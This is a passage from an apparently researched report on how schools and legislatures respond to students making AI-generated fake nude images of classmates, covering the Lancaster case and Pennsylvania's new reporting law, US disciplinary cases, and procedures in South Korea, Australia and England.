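The families argue that Title IX applies to the school because it received federal money through a programme that subsidises schools' internet access and a pandemic loan scheme. They also allege that the school discouraged students from talking to the police, that it withheld a yearbook investigators wanted, and that an assistant head told parents "boys will be boys". No court has ruled on these allegations. The families want damages and a court order requiring the school to adopt reporting policies and train its staff. They are also suing the two boys and their parents.

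The school asked the court in July 2026 to dismiss the case. Its lawyer, Rory Connaughton, argued that the tip had gone through Safe2Say to the attorney general's office, which is itself law enforcement and could have investigated or alerted local police but chose not to. A spokesman for the office said in 2024 that its staff pass tips to "the respective law enforcement or school personnel for review" and had done so in this case. He did not say whether the tip went to law enforcement or to the school.

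The state's chief prosecutor, whose office later prosecuted the boys, runs the tip line, so an administrator could reasonably have thought that the authorities already knew. This is the strongest evidence against blaming the school alone. But people reading tips in a state office have only a few lines of text, while the school could talk to the students. If the school mainly replied in December that the boy denied it, the office had little reason to open a case. The defence is also weaker for May 2024, when the school had more information and still left it to parents to call the police.

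Each side may have thought the other was dealing with the tip. A tip line makes that mistake easy, because two organizations receive the same warning and neither has to confirm who will act on it.

### Two unanimous votes and a stalled bill

Changing the reporting law took much longer than changing the criminal law, although nobody seems to have opposed it. Malone introduced a bill in September 2025. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican senator, then introduced Senate Bill 1050, which absorbed part of his. At a Senate hearing that November, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2025) testified in favour, arguing that a reporting duty would let police and child protection services act quickly. The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 19 November, as Downard reported in *Pa. bill closing 'gap' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* (2025). It then sat in the House Judiciary Committee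 for months.

In the spring the House passed its own bill, House Bill 2474. Nikki Rivera, a Democrat from Lancaster County and a former teacher, introduced it on 29 April 2026 with Kristin Marcell, a Republican from Bucks County, where a similar case had come up in the Council Rock district. The House passed it unanimously a week later, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House*. The bill then went to the Senate, where it stalled.

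By the summer each chamber had voted unanimously for much the same rule, but neither had passed the other's bill. Romeo and Knoll (2026), in *Pennsylvania cannot politicize child protection*, argued at the end of June that the only significant difference was whether the state needed another year before the duty began. Gabriella Romeo works for the Pennsylvania Coalition to Advance Respect (PCAR), which campaigns against sexual violence, and Susan Knoll works for YWCA Lancaster. Their title hints at another explanation, that each party wanted its own bill to become law. That is hard to prove, but it would fit the fact that Democrats ran the House committee and Republicans ran the Senate's.

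There were reasons to ask for a year's delay. The duty would fall on more than 70 kinds of mandated reporter, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Protecting our children*, and they would need training. Leslie Slingsby of Mission Kids told Public Source that the state-approved training did not yet cover explicit deepfakes. But a year's delay would also mean that a whole intake of students started school before the duty took effect.

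A different scandal seems to have got the bill moving. That summer a grand jury criticised football coaches at Cheltenham High School, near Philadelphia, for not reporting the repeated hazing of a player. Legislators combined hazing provisions with the Senate's bill and Rivera's bill in one law, which Governor Josh Shapiro had signed by 26 October 2026 (O'Mara, 2026, *Pennsylvania passes anti-hazing law after Cheltenham High School football abuse case*).

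WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026) reported a compromise under which the law takes effect after 90 days. That puts the start in late January 2027. Until then, a Pennsylvania school that learns of a fake is still under the rule that Adams applied.

### What House Bill 2474 requires

Rivera's bill as introduced, Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026), changed the old law in two places. It added sexual abuse of children and the unlawful dissemination of intimate images to the list of things staff must report even when a child is responsible, which alone would have reversed Adams's finding.

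It also created a separate reporting duty with a lower threshold. The older rule requires a reporter to suspect that a child is a victim of abuse, while the new one requires only reasonable cause to suspect "the existence of" child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, whether or not a minor made it. A teacher doesn't need to know who is in the picture or who made it.

Reporters must contact ChildLine by phone or online. School staff must do so immediately and only then tell the person in charge, so the head cannot decide to look into the matter quietly before it is reported. One report from each school is enough. The head must help the investigation, and intimidating a reporter or obstructing the inquiry can be a crime. After receiving a report, the state's Department of Human Services must send a copy to the police and may send one to the county child welfare agency.

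According to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026), the signed law keeps the core of this. Mandated reporters must tell ChildLine about all child sexual abuse material they become aware of, including material made by a minor, and the department forwards the reports to law enforcement. Rivera said the law left no guesswork about "whether the image that was created with AI is real or not".

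The November 2023 tip would very probably have met this test, even if it was a rumour and was followed by a denial. The sender had named a boy, a kind of image and a platform, and staff need only reasonable cause for suspicion, not proof.

Rivera's original text did not address some of the other things that went wrong at Lancaster. It did not require schools to tell the girls' parents, keep the students apart or secure phones, and it did not change how Safe2Say tips were routed. It also did not include a regular review of the law, which Cathleen Palm of the Center for Children's Justice had asked for because the reporting law lags behind changing criminal statutes. In response to the federal lawsuit, PCAR asked for trained staff and for schools to have working partnerships with police and local rape crisis centres.

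### Whether the duty should be this strict

Supporters of a strict duty to report mainly argue that it saves time. At the Senate hearing, a witness said that one referral can lead police to devices and offenders "before further harm can occur", according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania bill seeks to close 'loophole' for AI-generated child sexual abuse materials* (2025). Gabriella Glenning, a Montgomery County prosecutor, added that determining whether an image is authentic now takes substantial investigative resources, which is a reason to leave this to investigators rather than an assistant head.

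Lancaster supports this argument, with some qualifications. The boys carried on until May 2024, and Pennycuick spoke of "six more months of agony". But nobody has published how many of the 347 images, or how many of the 60 victims, date from after the tip. The parents complained at the end of May, and police did not get the phone until August. At that pace, a call in November 2023 would have produced it in about February. One quiet conversation that November had not stopped the boys, and the images ended before police seized the phone, which suggests that they ended because many people found out.

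Even so, February would have been better than August. If police had investigated that winter, the girls would probably also have learned months earlier what had happened to them, which may be the larger benefit.

The main worry is that sending every report to the police treats a 12-year-old who made one picture and showed nobody the same as a boy who made hundreds. As introduced, the bill made the copy to the police compulsory and the copy to child welfare optional, which is odd for a law about children, some of whom may be in trouble themselves. Washington lets a school report to either, and its child protection staff can screen a report out.

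The duty's wording also covers real images, so it appears to apply when a counsellor learns that a girl sent her boyfriend a naked photo. Legislators may not have meant to put her in a police file, and the police may do nothing with the report, but a teenager who hears how the duty works may decide not to talk to a counsellor.

A strict duty to report takes control away from victims, because the report goes in whether the girl wants it or not. In Lancaster, victims looked at the pictures with detectives during the investigation, and one young woman told the judge "how excruciating it is to bring these feelings up again and again". Romeo and Knoll, who support the law, also describe the harm of retelling the story to school officials, detectives and advocates. But the Lancaster girls had no control under the old rule either, since most of them didn't know. According to Romeo and Knoll, one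 of the girls suggested the change that all the bills contained. Her view deserves more weight here than a general worry about autonomy because she has been through it, though she can't speak for a girl who would have wanted it kept quiet.

Over-reporting is harder to judge because the law hasn't taken effect, but there are reasons to expect some. The threshold for reporting is low and the penalty for wilfully staying silent is severe, so nervous teachers will probably report even jokes and rumours. Investigators are already busy. Romeo and Knoll cite more than 145,000 reports in a year to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about the use of AI to alter or engage with child sexual abuse material. If ChildLine fills up with weak reports, the next tip like Lancaster's could be delayed. The rule of one report per school will help a little.

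In a brief for Stanford, Pfefferkorn had asked states to name fake nudes in their reporting laws, and Pennsylvania has now done so. This seems plainly right, because the law should have been clear before the Lancaster and Issaquah cases. But a clear law need not send every case to the police. Pennsylvania could have required a call to ChildLine every time and let its staff decide which cases to refer to the police, with a rule that they always refer cases involving several victims or continued sharing. Under that rule, the Lancaster case would have gone to the police. However, this approach would have relied on ChildLine to read reports quickly and judge them well, and after what happened to the Safe2Say tip, it is easy to see why legislators preferred not to.

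## From December 2023: expulsion, arrest or education for the students responsible

Reporting a case to the police or child protection does not settle what should happen to the 13- or 14-year-old who made the pictures. Between December 2023 and March 2024, three American schools responded very differently. A school in Miami-Dade County suspended two boys, and the police then arrested them. A school district in Beverly Hills expelled five students. Laguna Beach High School, also in California, held panel discussions and did not disclose any punishment.

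### Miami-Dade: a felony charge

Police in Miami-Dade County, Florida, say that two boys at Pinecrest Cove Academy used AI to make fake nudes of classmates over the Thanksgiving break in 2023. The victims included boys as well as girls, which is unusual. The images were made off campus. The school still called the police, wrote to parents and suspended the boys for ten days, according to 99.1 WQIK's *Students Busted Using AI to Make Inappropriate Images of Classmates* (2023). The police then arrested both for "promotion of altered sexual depictions without consent", according to NBC Miami's *Miami-Dade students facing charges for allegedly using AI to create nude pics*.

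The boys, aged 13 and 14, were charged with third-degree felonies under a 2022 state law, according to a Wired investigation cited in *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic* (Williams, 2024). An adult can get up to five years in prison for a third-degree felony, the same grade of crime as grand theft auto. Press coverage seems to stop at the arrests. Juvenile records are largely confidential in Florida, so a prosecutor could have dropped the case, or a judge could have ordered probation, without the public knowing.

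Anna Gjika, a sociologist who studies sexual abuse among young people, told Williams that the boys would probably have faced a lighter punishment for spreading real nude photos. Florida's sexting law partly supports this. The first time a minor sends another minor a nude photo, it is a noncriminal violation punished by eight hours of community service or a $60 fine, although prosecutors can bring more serious charges if the picture shows sexual conduct. Unlike the sexting law, which was written for teenagers, the 2022 law seems to have been written with adults in mind.

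### Beverly Hills: five expulsions

On 21 February 2024, administrators at Beverly Vista Middle School learned that eighth-grade boys had made and shared fake sexual images of girls in their grade, aged 12 and 13. Most of the boys were probably 13 or 14. The district called the police, identified the students within a day and kept them out of school while it investigated. It also sent a message headed "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence" to parents, staff and older students, as Singer reported.

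The message asked people to come forward with information. It also warned that any student found "creating, disseminating, or in possession of" such images could face expulsion. The warning worked against the request, because students with the most information often have one of the images on their own phones, and their safest response was to delete it and keep quiet.

The district counted 16 victims and five "egregiously involved" students, according to KTLA's *5 middle school students expelled over AI nude photo scandal*. The school board voted in closed session on 6 March to expel five students (Beverly Press, 2024). The district told Singer that state law barred it from confirming that the expelled students were the ones who had made the images.

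The superintendent, Michael Bregy, said he wanted to set a national precedent that schools must not allow this. In a gentler letter to parents, he wrote that "kids are still learning and growing". A mother told ABC7 that she did not blame the children, whose parents should have known what they were doing online, but she thought the school had to make an example of them.

Expulsion was the heaviest penalty anyone could be sure of imposing. The police called their inquiry noncriminal, according to The Washington Times (2024). A student who shared a real nude of a classmate could conceivably have faced prosecution, but it was unclear whether any California law covered a fake, according to The Star's *Scandal over AI-generated nudes at US middle school exposes gaps in law* (2024). Victims could sue for up to $150,000 if the maker had acted with malice, according to an NBC News report in the AI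 Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. The governor signed a law on AI CSAM that September, too late to apply to this case.

A 13-year-old in Florida was charged with a felony and suspended for ten days, while eighth-graders in California were expelled for much the same conduct but, as far as is known, not charged.

### What a school must do before it expels

The Beverly Hills families agreed not to contest the expulsions, so the board held no formal hearing, according to The Daily Beast's *Five Beverly Hills Eighth Graders Expelled for Spreading AI Nudes of Classmates* (2024). If the families had contested the expulsions, the district would have had to prove much more.

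Since the Supreme Court decided *Goss v. Lopez* in 1975, American public schools have had to give students due process before excluding them. For a suspension of ten days or less, the school only has to tell the student what he is accused of and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and hear his side. One conversation can cover all of this. The school can send home a student who poses a danger and hear him soon afterwards. The Court said that longer exclusions may need more formal procedures, so the ten days in Miami-Dade were the longest suspension a school could impose after only a conversation.

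California's rules for expulsion are much stricter. Schools must give families the discipline rules in writing every year, a duty that Mountain View Whisman School District's *Suspension and Expulsion/Due Process* assigns to its principals. The family must get written notice of the charges at least ten days before an expulsion hearing. The student may bring a lawyer, see the documents, question the school's witnesses and call his own. The board needs substantial evidence to expel and cannot rely on hearsay alone. For sexual harassment, it must also find either that other means of correction have failed or are not feasible, or that the student's presence is a continuing danger to someone's physical safety. The student can appeal to the county board of education.

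Some of these rules are hard to satisfy in a case about fake sexual images. If the pictures have disappeared and the girls know of them only from friends, the board may have only hearsay unless a boy admits it or a student who saw them testifies. A first offence involving pictures is also hard to treat as a threat to "physical safety", so a district would probably have to argue that nothing short of expulsion would work. The girls might have to answer questions from the boys' lawyers.

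An uncontested expulsion spares everyone this, but it also leaves the evidence of what each boy did untested. A court brief published by Stanford Law School (2022) argued that a full hearing makes just results more likely, and that California districts' practices keep families from getting one. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Beverly Hills pressured the parents.

Expulsion in California is also not necessarily permanent. For most offences, the board must set a date to consider readmission, no later than the end of the following semester. The Beverly Hills students could therefore have asked to return to the district around the end of 2024.

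A juvenile court decides whether the child committed a particular crime, which the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The child has the right to a lawyer and to stay silent. If the case is proved, the court adjudicates him delinquent and chooses a response, such as counselling, probation or custody, largely to rehabilitate him. A school decides whether the student broke its rules and whether he can stay, and it needs less proof than the court.

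Schools and law enforcement can both act on the same images, because school discipline does not count as criminal punishment. But the two processes can interfere with each other. A boy who expects charges may be told by his lawyer to say nothing at school, and what he has already told an assistant principal may end up in a police report, as it did in Issaquah.

### Laguna Beach: an unknown outcome

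On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the Beverly Hills vote, Laguna Beach High School's principal, Jason Allemann, emailed parents about "inappropriate images" of students made with AI. *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI 'Deepfakes'* (Banerji, 2024) reported that at least one boy had made images of girls and shared them with other boys. The police helped with the inquiry but declined to give details because minors were involved, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Laguna Beach High School investigates 'inappropriate' AI-generated images of students* (2024). The students' ages were not published, and no charge became public.

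The district said only that it handled each incident case by case. Privacy law protects individual discipline records, and Banerji could not find out at the end of the year whether anyone had been punished. The school did discuss its plans to educate students, through panels held during the school day with counsellors, psychologists, library specialists and the police officer assigned to the school. The district described its aim as a "careful balance between accountability and empathy", according to California Insider's *Laguna Beach High School Investigating Fake Nude Photos of Students*.

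Keeping a teenager's punishment secret protects him from being known for years for something he did at 15, but it also prevents other students from learning from it. The girls in the pictures had one way to find out about any punishment, which was to file a formal complaint of sexual harassment. The Title IX rules then in force entitled a student who did so to a written decision that included any sanctions. It isn't known whether any of the girls filed one.

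### The case for removal and prosecution

That same spring, a 13-year-old girl at Aliso Viejo Middle School, also in Orange County, learned that a boy in several of her classes had put her face on a nude body. *Fast rise in AI nudes of teens has unprepared schools, legal system* (Cain and Darwish, 2024) reported her family's account. The school moved one boy who had shared the picture out of her classes, but he kept harassing her elsewhere. The boy who had made it stayed in her class. "I don't want him near me," she said. Her stepmother had reported the pictures, but said the district took over ten days to get in touch, and only after she made a formal complaint. The district eventually found that the boy who made the picture had made images of several students, and said he and the boy who shared them had faced "disciplinary consequences", according to Ed Post's *Schools Largely Unprepared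 to Address AI Manipulation of Student Photos*.

The best argument for removing the boy is that the girl has to attend school even if he is in the room. Some of the teachers interviewed for *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) argued for expulsion for this reason. Of the 17 teachers, all from US middle and high schools, 16 expected their schools to expel the student, suspend him or send him to an alternative school (a separate disciplinary programme), though none of the 17 knew of a case at their own school.

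But this is an argument for keeping the students apart, and expulsion is only one way to do that. One teacher described a "stay-away order", a notice in the school's system that two students may not be in a room together. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the school and the number of victims. Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills middle school rocked by AI-generated nude images of students* (2024) reports that Beverly Vista was the district's only middle school and had about 750 students in three grades. Keeping five boys away from 16 girls in the same grade would have been close to impossible there, which makes the expulsions easier to defend than they would be at a large school with one victim.

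The argument for prosecution is that the harm is serious. A suspension puts a fake sexual image in the same category as a fight in the corridor, and a victim may reasonably want a public authority to call it a crime. In Fox 11 Los Angeles' *AI-generated nude photos of Laguna Beach HS students under investigation*, Becker, a California legislator working on a bill, said, "This is not a laughing matter. These are serious crimes."

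Some of the people Pfefferkorn interviewed agreed, rejecting the idea that these were just kids making bad decisions. One legislator or aide supported criminal punishment because of what that person called the adult nature of the crime. These views are most persuasive when a boy carries on for months, as in Lancaster, though the court there ordered only probation, community service and restitution.

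### The case against treating children as adult offenders

Pfefferkorn disagrees with them. She calls the conduct a form of image-based sexual abuse, but she argues that children should not face the same consequences for it as adults. Several of her interviewees pointed out that minors' brains are still developing, so they cannot fully grasp the harm they do, and that what happens on a screen can seem less real to them. Children may also assume that an app they found in an app store or through an advertisement is legal.

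The last point is weaker than it looks, because Pfefferkorn herself cites a study in which a large majority of under-18s recognised that making such images of other children is illegal. The others are stronger, because a boy can know that something is illegal and still have little idea how it will affect the girl.

She also notes that the United States locks up young people at higher rates than other countries do, and cites *Why Youth Incarceration Fails*, a review by the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass imprisonment. This evidence is less directly relevant to fake sexual images, since the courts in Almendralejo and Lancaster both kept the students out of custody. For most boys, the likelier harm is being charged with a felony at 13 and living with the charge for months or years.

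Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a Massachusetts non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, told the US news organisation The 19th (2025) that when prosecutors have discretion over charges, young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth are more likely to be charged. She also thinks that if the law allows only adult penalties or none, most prosecutors will choose none.

Opponents of expulsion say that it takes students out of school when school is what they most need. One teacher told Wei and colleagues that an expelled student would "try something else in another context", because nobody had dealt with the cause. He could also target girls at his next school. Strict discipline sometimes punishes the wrong student, too. The victim expelled in Louisiana had attacked a boy who was showing other people a fake nude image of her (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025, *13-year-old girl attacked a boy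 showing an AI-generated nude image*).

The gentler options have problems too. Three of the 17 teachers worked at schools that already used restorative justice, and two of them doubted it would suit these cases. They thought that the harm could not be undone and that a meeting with the boy could traumatise the girl again. She will not benefit from the meeting if he treats it as a way to avoid punishment.

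Another teacher said some students get one mild warning after another until they make a deepfake and are arrested, and she blamed the school for not stopping them earlier. Her point supports firm consequences from the start, rather than either a day at home or a felony charge. Neither side says much about what happens to the girl afterward. *Surfacing Tech-Powered Sexual Harassment in K-12 Schools* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) found that schools concentrated on serious consequences for perpetrators without providing support to victims.

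### Laws that provide counselling or classes

Most of the new state laws ignore the problem. Some of the legislators and aides Pfefferkorn interviewed conceded that they had not really had child offenders in mind when they drafted their bills. A few states have done more, and The 19th described several of their laws:

| State | What the law provides |
| --- | --- |
| South Carolina | The law on AI CSAM, passed in 2025, sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends behavioural health counselling as part of the adjudication |
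| Massachusetts | A 2024 law directs adolescents who break it to an education programme about the law and the effects of sexting |
| Florida | A 2025 law makes a first offence of using intimate images to harass a misdemeanour and a repeat offence a felony; anyone who profits commits a felony the first time |
| Louisiana | A minimum of five years in jail, whatever the offender's age |

South Carolina's law comes closest to what Pfefferkorn wants, but it only recommends counselling, so a judge can leave it out. The Massachusetts programme has a wider reach, but a course on sexting is poorly suited to a boy whose victim never sent anyone a picture. In Florida the steps in the table depend on money and repeat offences, so they benefit a first offender of 40 as much as one of 14. Louisiana's minimum may matter less in practice because juvenile courts generally take age into account.

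Prosecutors can also avoid charges without any new law by sending a child to a diversion programme, which the child completes instead of going to court. Florida prosecutors did this long before nudify apps existed. Two girls aged 15 and 16 from the Fort Myers area had pasted a classmate's head onto the body of a half-nude child and posted the pictures online. As the victim's father had asked, they went before a board that explains to young offenders the harm they have done and assigns a punishment, according to Fox News (2014). In another case, three 13-year-olds accused of running an Instagram account for explicit photos of other minors got therapy and community service, according to KSL's *Juveniles to get therapy for child porn Instagram account*.

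The father's role in the first case is worth copying. Diversion is often criticised as lenient to the offender at the victim's expense, but that criticism is much harder to make when the victim's family has asked for diversion.

Schools can include a similar bargain in their own rules. Schools in Baldwin, New York, suspend students who make deepfakes of classmates or staff, but can shorten a long suspension if the student attends counselling for a set period. The superintendent, Shari Camhi, told Banerji that students also need a way to make amends and return to school.

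### Whether any sanction prevents repetition

Nobody seems to have tracked whether students punished for fake sexual images did it again. The available evidence is indirect, and both sides draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

The main evidence for punishment is a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, in which people who had committed image-based sexual abuse named the threat of jail as one of the strongest deterrents. The 19th reports that the organisation has always supported criminal penalties for this reason. But the survey predates the current apps, and what people say would have stopped them is an unreliable guide to what a 13-year-old with a free app will do. If most teenagers already know that the images are illegal, those who make them anyway either do not expect to be caught or do not think about the consequences.

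Bregy hoped that punishing his students would deter others. The Laguna Beach case, about an hour's drive away, surfaced less than three weeks after the board's vote. That is not encouraging, but it is hardly a fair test of deterrence, because the images may have been made before the vote and nobody can count the boys who read about Beverly Hills and decided against making such images.

The evidence for education is no better. Banerji found that signs of success were "difficult to pin down". The founder of one company that sells such programmes said that teachers reported more empathy among students, but she has a financial interest in the programmes, and more empathy does not necessarily mean that fewer students will make these images. The doubts about suspension and custody come from research on other kinds of misbehaviour, which may not apply to a boy who has never been in trouble before.

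These cases offer limited evidence about what does not work. After the questioning in Lancaster and the change of classes in Aliso Viejo, each boy was free to carry on, and adults had no way of noticing if he did.

Districts could answer part of the question from their own records by counting how many students they disciplined for fakes were later reported again. Pfefferkorn suggests that schools share aggregated or anonymised information with researchers, though she notes that even this carries some privacy risk. Any one school would have very few cases, so a state would have to collect the counts.

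## From 2024: national procedures in South Korea, Australia and England

The American schools mostly worked out their response during the crisis, with advice from their own lawyers. In South Korea, Australia and England, a ministry or regulator has written at least part of the procedure in advance, including whom to call, who may look at a picture and what staff must record. Parents and officials can then check whether a school followed it.

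### South Korea: a national count of cases

In late August 2024, South Koreans learned that members of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of girls and women they knew. Many of the rooms were organised around a particular school or university. Lists of supposedly affected schools spread on social media, and students tried to find out whether they were in the pictures.

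The Ministry of Education set up an emergency task force on 28 August and collected cases from the regional education offices. Its first count, starting from January, found 196 reports, 186 about students and 10 about teachers. Of the 196, 179 had already gone to the police. The total rose to 434 reports covering 617 victims by 6 September, and to 504 reports covering 833 victims, 799 of them students, by 27 September. By early November the number of victims had passed 900, not counting universities.

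The 238 reports added in the first ten days included old cases, because the count covered the whole year and girls came forward as they heard the news. The increase does not mean that students were suddenly making more images. Growth slowed later in September, to 70 reports in three weeks, which fits this explanation.

The official count also missed people. In the week of the ministry's first count, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union ran its own survey of roughly 2,500 people. Of these, 517 reported direct or indirect experience of such images, including 204 teachers, whereas the ministry had received reports concerning 10 teachers. The union's figure is not a national estimate, since people chose whether to answer and two colleagues could describe the same case. But a gap that large suggests that many teachers had not officially reported what happened to them.

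The ministry could count cases quickly because South Korea already had a procedure for what its law calls school violence, which includes sexual and online abuse. A school must tell the local education office about a case within 48 hours of learning of it. It must also separate the accused student from the victim at the outset, for up to seven days, unless the victim objects. A committee at the education office then chooses the penalty, which ranges from a written apology to a transfer or, in high school, expulsion. The head may settle a case inside the school only if it is minor and the victim's family agrees.

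Under this procedure, individual schools no longer make the decision on which Beverly Hills and Laguna Beach differed. The consequences also last longer, because serious penalties go on the student's school record, where universities can see them, and some stay there for four years after graduation. The student's family therefore has a strong reason to fight a penalty in court, which can prolong the case for the victim too.

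In South Korea, staff who learn of a sexual offence against a minor must report it to the police at once, whoever committed it. Students can call 117, a 24-hour police-run line for school violence. Because the people who answer it work with the police, confusion over who is handling a report, as happened with the Lancaster tip, is less likely. A state-funded centre for victims of digital sex crimes asks platforms to delete the images. By 6 September the ministry had referred 184 of the 434 reports for this kind of help.

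Within weeks, in September 2024, the National Assembly also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000 at the time). Police identified 963 suspects in deepfake sex crimes during a crackdown from late August 2024 to March 2025. Of these, 669 were teenagers, and 72 were between 10 and 13. Children that age are too young for criminal punishment in South Korea, though a juvenile court can order measures such as probation, so the school procedure probably matters more for them than the new law.

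### Australia: the police first

In June 2024, fake nude images of about 50 girls at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a private school west of Melbourne, circulated online. The girls were in years 9 to 12, mostly aged 14 to 18. Victoria Police said that someone in the nearby Melton area had received several of the images on Friday 7 June. Within days they arrested a teenage boy, then released him while they continued their inquiries.

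In Victoria, an adult who keeps quiet about a sexual offence against a child under 16 commits a crime only if the suspected offender is 18 or older, so this law does not require adults at a school to call the police about a younger suspect. Queensland's law has a similar limit, and the Lancaster district attorney found the same kind of gap in Pennsylvania. The New South Wales offence of concealing child abuse is not limited to adult offenders.

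Victoria fills most of the gap with instructions that require school staff to contact the police about sexual offending by students. Staff who ignore the instructions may face discipline, but not the criminal penalty for concealing an adult's offence. This seems sensible, because it gets the case to investigators without threatening a teacher with prison for misjudging a 14-year-old. But it depends on staff knowing the instructions and on private schools taking them as seriously as government schools do.

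The national regulator, eSafety, advises schools to go to the police first, but this advice is not law and eSafety cannot discipline a school that ignores it. Its legal power is over online services, which it can order to remove an intimate image shared without consent, normally within 24 hours. A girl or her parents can ask eSafety to do this without going through the school. Nobody outside the school had the job of getting images removed in Lancaster or Issaquah.

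In June 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said under-18s had made more than twice as many reports of digitally altered intimate images to eSafety in the previous 18 months as in the seven years before. About four in five of the reports involved girls. She wrote to Australia's education ministers asking them to make sure schools followed the reporting laws, because public cases and people in education had made it clear to her that schools did not always do so. This is the best official evidence on whether Australian schools comply, but it does not show how often they fail to.

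### England: the procedure step by step

English schools follow two main documents. *Keeping children safe in education* is statutory guidance, which schools must take into account. The UK Council for Internet Safety's advice of March 2024 is not binding, but it gives detailed, step-by-step instructions on naked images.

**Who is told.** Every school has a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff responsible for child protection. The UK Council for Internet Safety's one-page summary for frontline staff tells teachers who hear of an image to report it to the lead immediately. Teachers do not investigate. The lead then meets the member of staff who heard the report and others who deal with safeguarding. They consider how far the picture has spread, whether a child is in danger and whether another school needs to know.

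**When the police and children's services are called.** The lead must refer the case immediately to the police, to the local council's social workers, or to both if any of these is true:

- an adult is involved
- there is reason to think somebody has coerced, blackmailed or groomed a child, or there are doubts about a child's capacity to consent
- the images seem to show sexual acts that are violent or unusual for the child's age
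- the images show sexual acts and a child in them is under 13
- a child is at immediate risk of harm, for example because she seems suicidal.

Otherwise the school may deal with the matter itself, provided that the lead knows enough to judge the risks, and can refer it later.

This list does not suit fakes well. Suppose a 15-year-old boy makes a fake picture of a 14-year-old classmate standing naked and shows it to his friends. No adult took part, nobody blackmailed her and the picture shows no sexual act. Unless she is at immediate risk, the case arguably meets none of the five conditions. But the same advice tells schools to always refer cases with abusive or aggravating factors to the police. It uses a classification by two American researchers, David Finkelhor and Janis Wolak, who count a case as aggravated if a picture was taken or sent without the knowing or willing participation of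 the young person in it, and this is true of nearly every fake.

A safeguarding lead who follows only the list could therefore keep the boy's case inside the school, while one who follows the classification would send it to the police. Referral is the safer reading, and the Safeguarding Network's *AI-Generated Child Abuse Material (AI CSAM)* (2026), written for safeguarding leads, supports it. It says that making or sharing AI CSAM probably meets the threshold of harm at which social workers become involved, and that schools should treat any AI-generated sexual image of a pupil's peers as abuse.

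Staff should not view the picture, because looking at it can add to the child's distress, and they are banned from copying, storing or sharing it. If staff have no other way to establish the facts, the UK Council for Internet Safety asks schools to choose a viewer of the same sex as the child where possible, and to offer that person support afterwards. In one of the council's examples, which involves a real photo, a 13-year-old girl first denied taking any picture and then said she was clothed in it, while a friend said she was naked. The safeguarding lead looked at the photo in the head's office, with the head present, and then referred the case.

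That example is less useful for a fake, because both girls would agree that the picture does not show her body. Staff mainly need to know whether it is sexual and who has it, and pupils can usually tell them.

In England, the Education Act 2011 lets school staff search pupils for devices, and search the data on those devices, without parental consent. Teachers can delete material, or keep it as evidence, if they reasonably suspect that it has been or could be used to cause harm or commit an offence. This gives English staff a clearer basis for taking a phone than the Issaquah assistant principal seems to have had. If the police seize a phone and find naked images of somebody other than its owner, the owner is unlikely to get it back, because removing every trace of the images is difficult and returning the phone could count as supplying an indecent image.

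English schools have conflicting instructions on whether pupils should delete the images. Where no outside agency is needed, the UK Council for Internet Safety tells schools usually to set pupils a deadline for deleting the images from every device and account, and to warn them that keeping one is a crime. A guide specifically on AI images, which the National Crime Agency helped to write, came out in June 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’* (2025). In the guide, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, tells staff to encourage the young person not to delete messages, images or usernames that could be evidence. The charity also lists reporting to the police as an ordinary step, without first asking staff to judge whether the case is serious enough.

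The newer guide is better for fakes. If a boy deletes a picture in front of a teacher, he can make another that evening, and the messages showing who received the first would be gone. The older advice makes more sense for a couple who willingly swapped photos and regret it.

Parents should have one named member of staff as their contact. The lead asks the pupil who made the image where it has gone and why he made it, explains that the law covers AI images, and discusses why consent matters even though the girl never posed. Police must record the offence but can close the case under outcome 21, a code meaning that further action is not in the public interest. The code is meant for cases without abuse, malice or persistence, so it is unlikely to apply to a boy who spread fakes to humiliate a girl. In some circumstances, police can still disclose an outcome 21 case years later, when the pupil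 applies for work with children.

The girl can use Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline, to get an image taken offline. In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports through it about images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images were made with AI. As with eSafety, a child can use the service without telling her school.

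The lead records every decision with the date and reasons, including decisions to search a phone or delete a picture, and keeps no copy of the image in the file.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

The 2024 advice already covered AI images, and the law firm HCR Law points out that the government's guidance on nudes applies equally to sexual deepfakes. The new edition of *Keeping children safe in education*, in force since 1 September 2026, adds AI images to the statutory guidance.

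The government first proposed to refer to "self-generated" intimate images, including those made with AI, and 71 per cent of those who answered this question in the consultation agreed. Some objected that the phrase could exclude pictures made without the child's knowledge, such as a fake of a classmate. The Department for Education accepted the point and replaced the phrase with "making or sharing" nudes and semi-nudes (*Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response*, 2026). SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* explains that this includes pictures that somebody else created, digitally altered or generated entirely with AI.

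The word "making" matters most when a boy keeps the picture on his phone and doesn't send it to anyone. In Washington State, such a picture of a teenager may fall outside the offences that apply to minors, but an English school must now respond to it.

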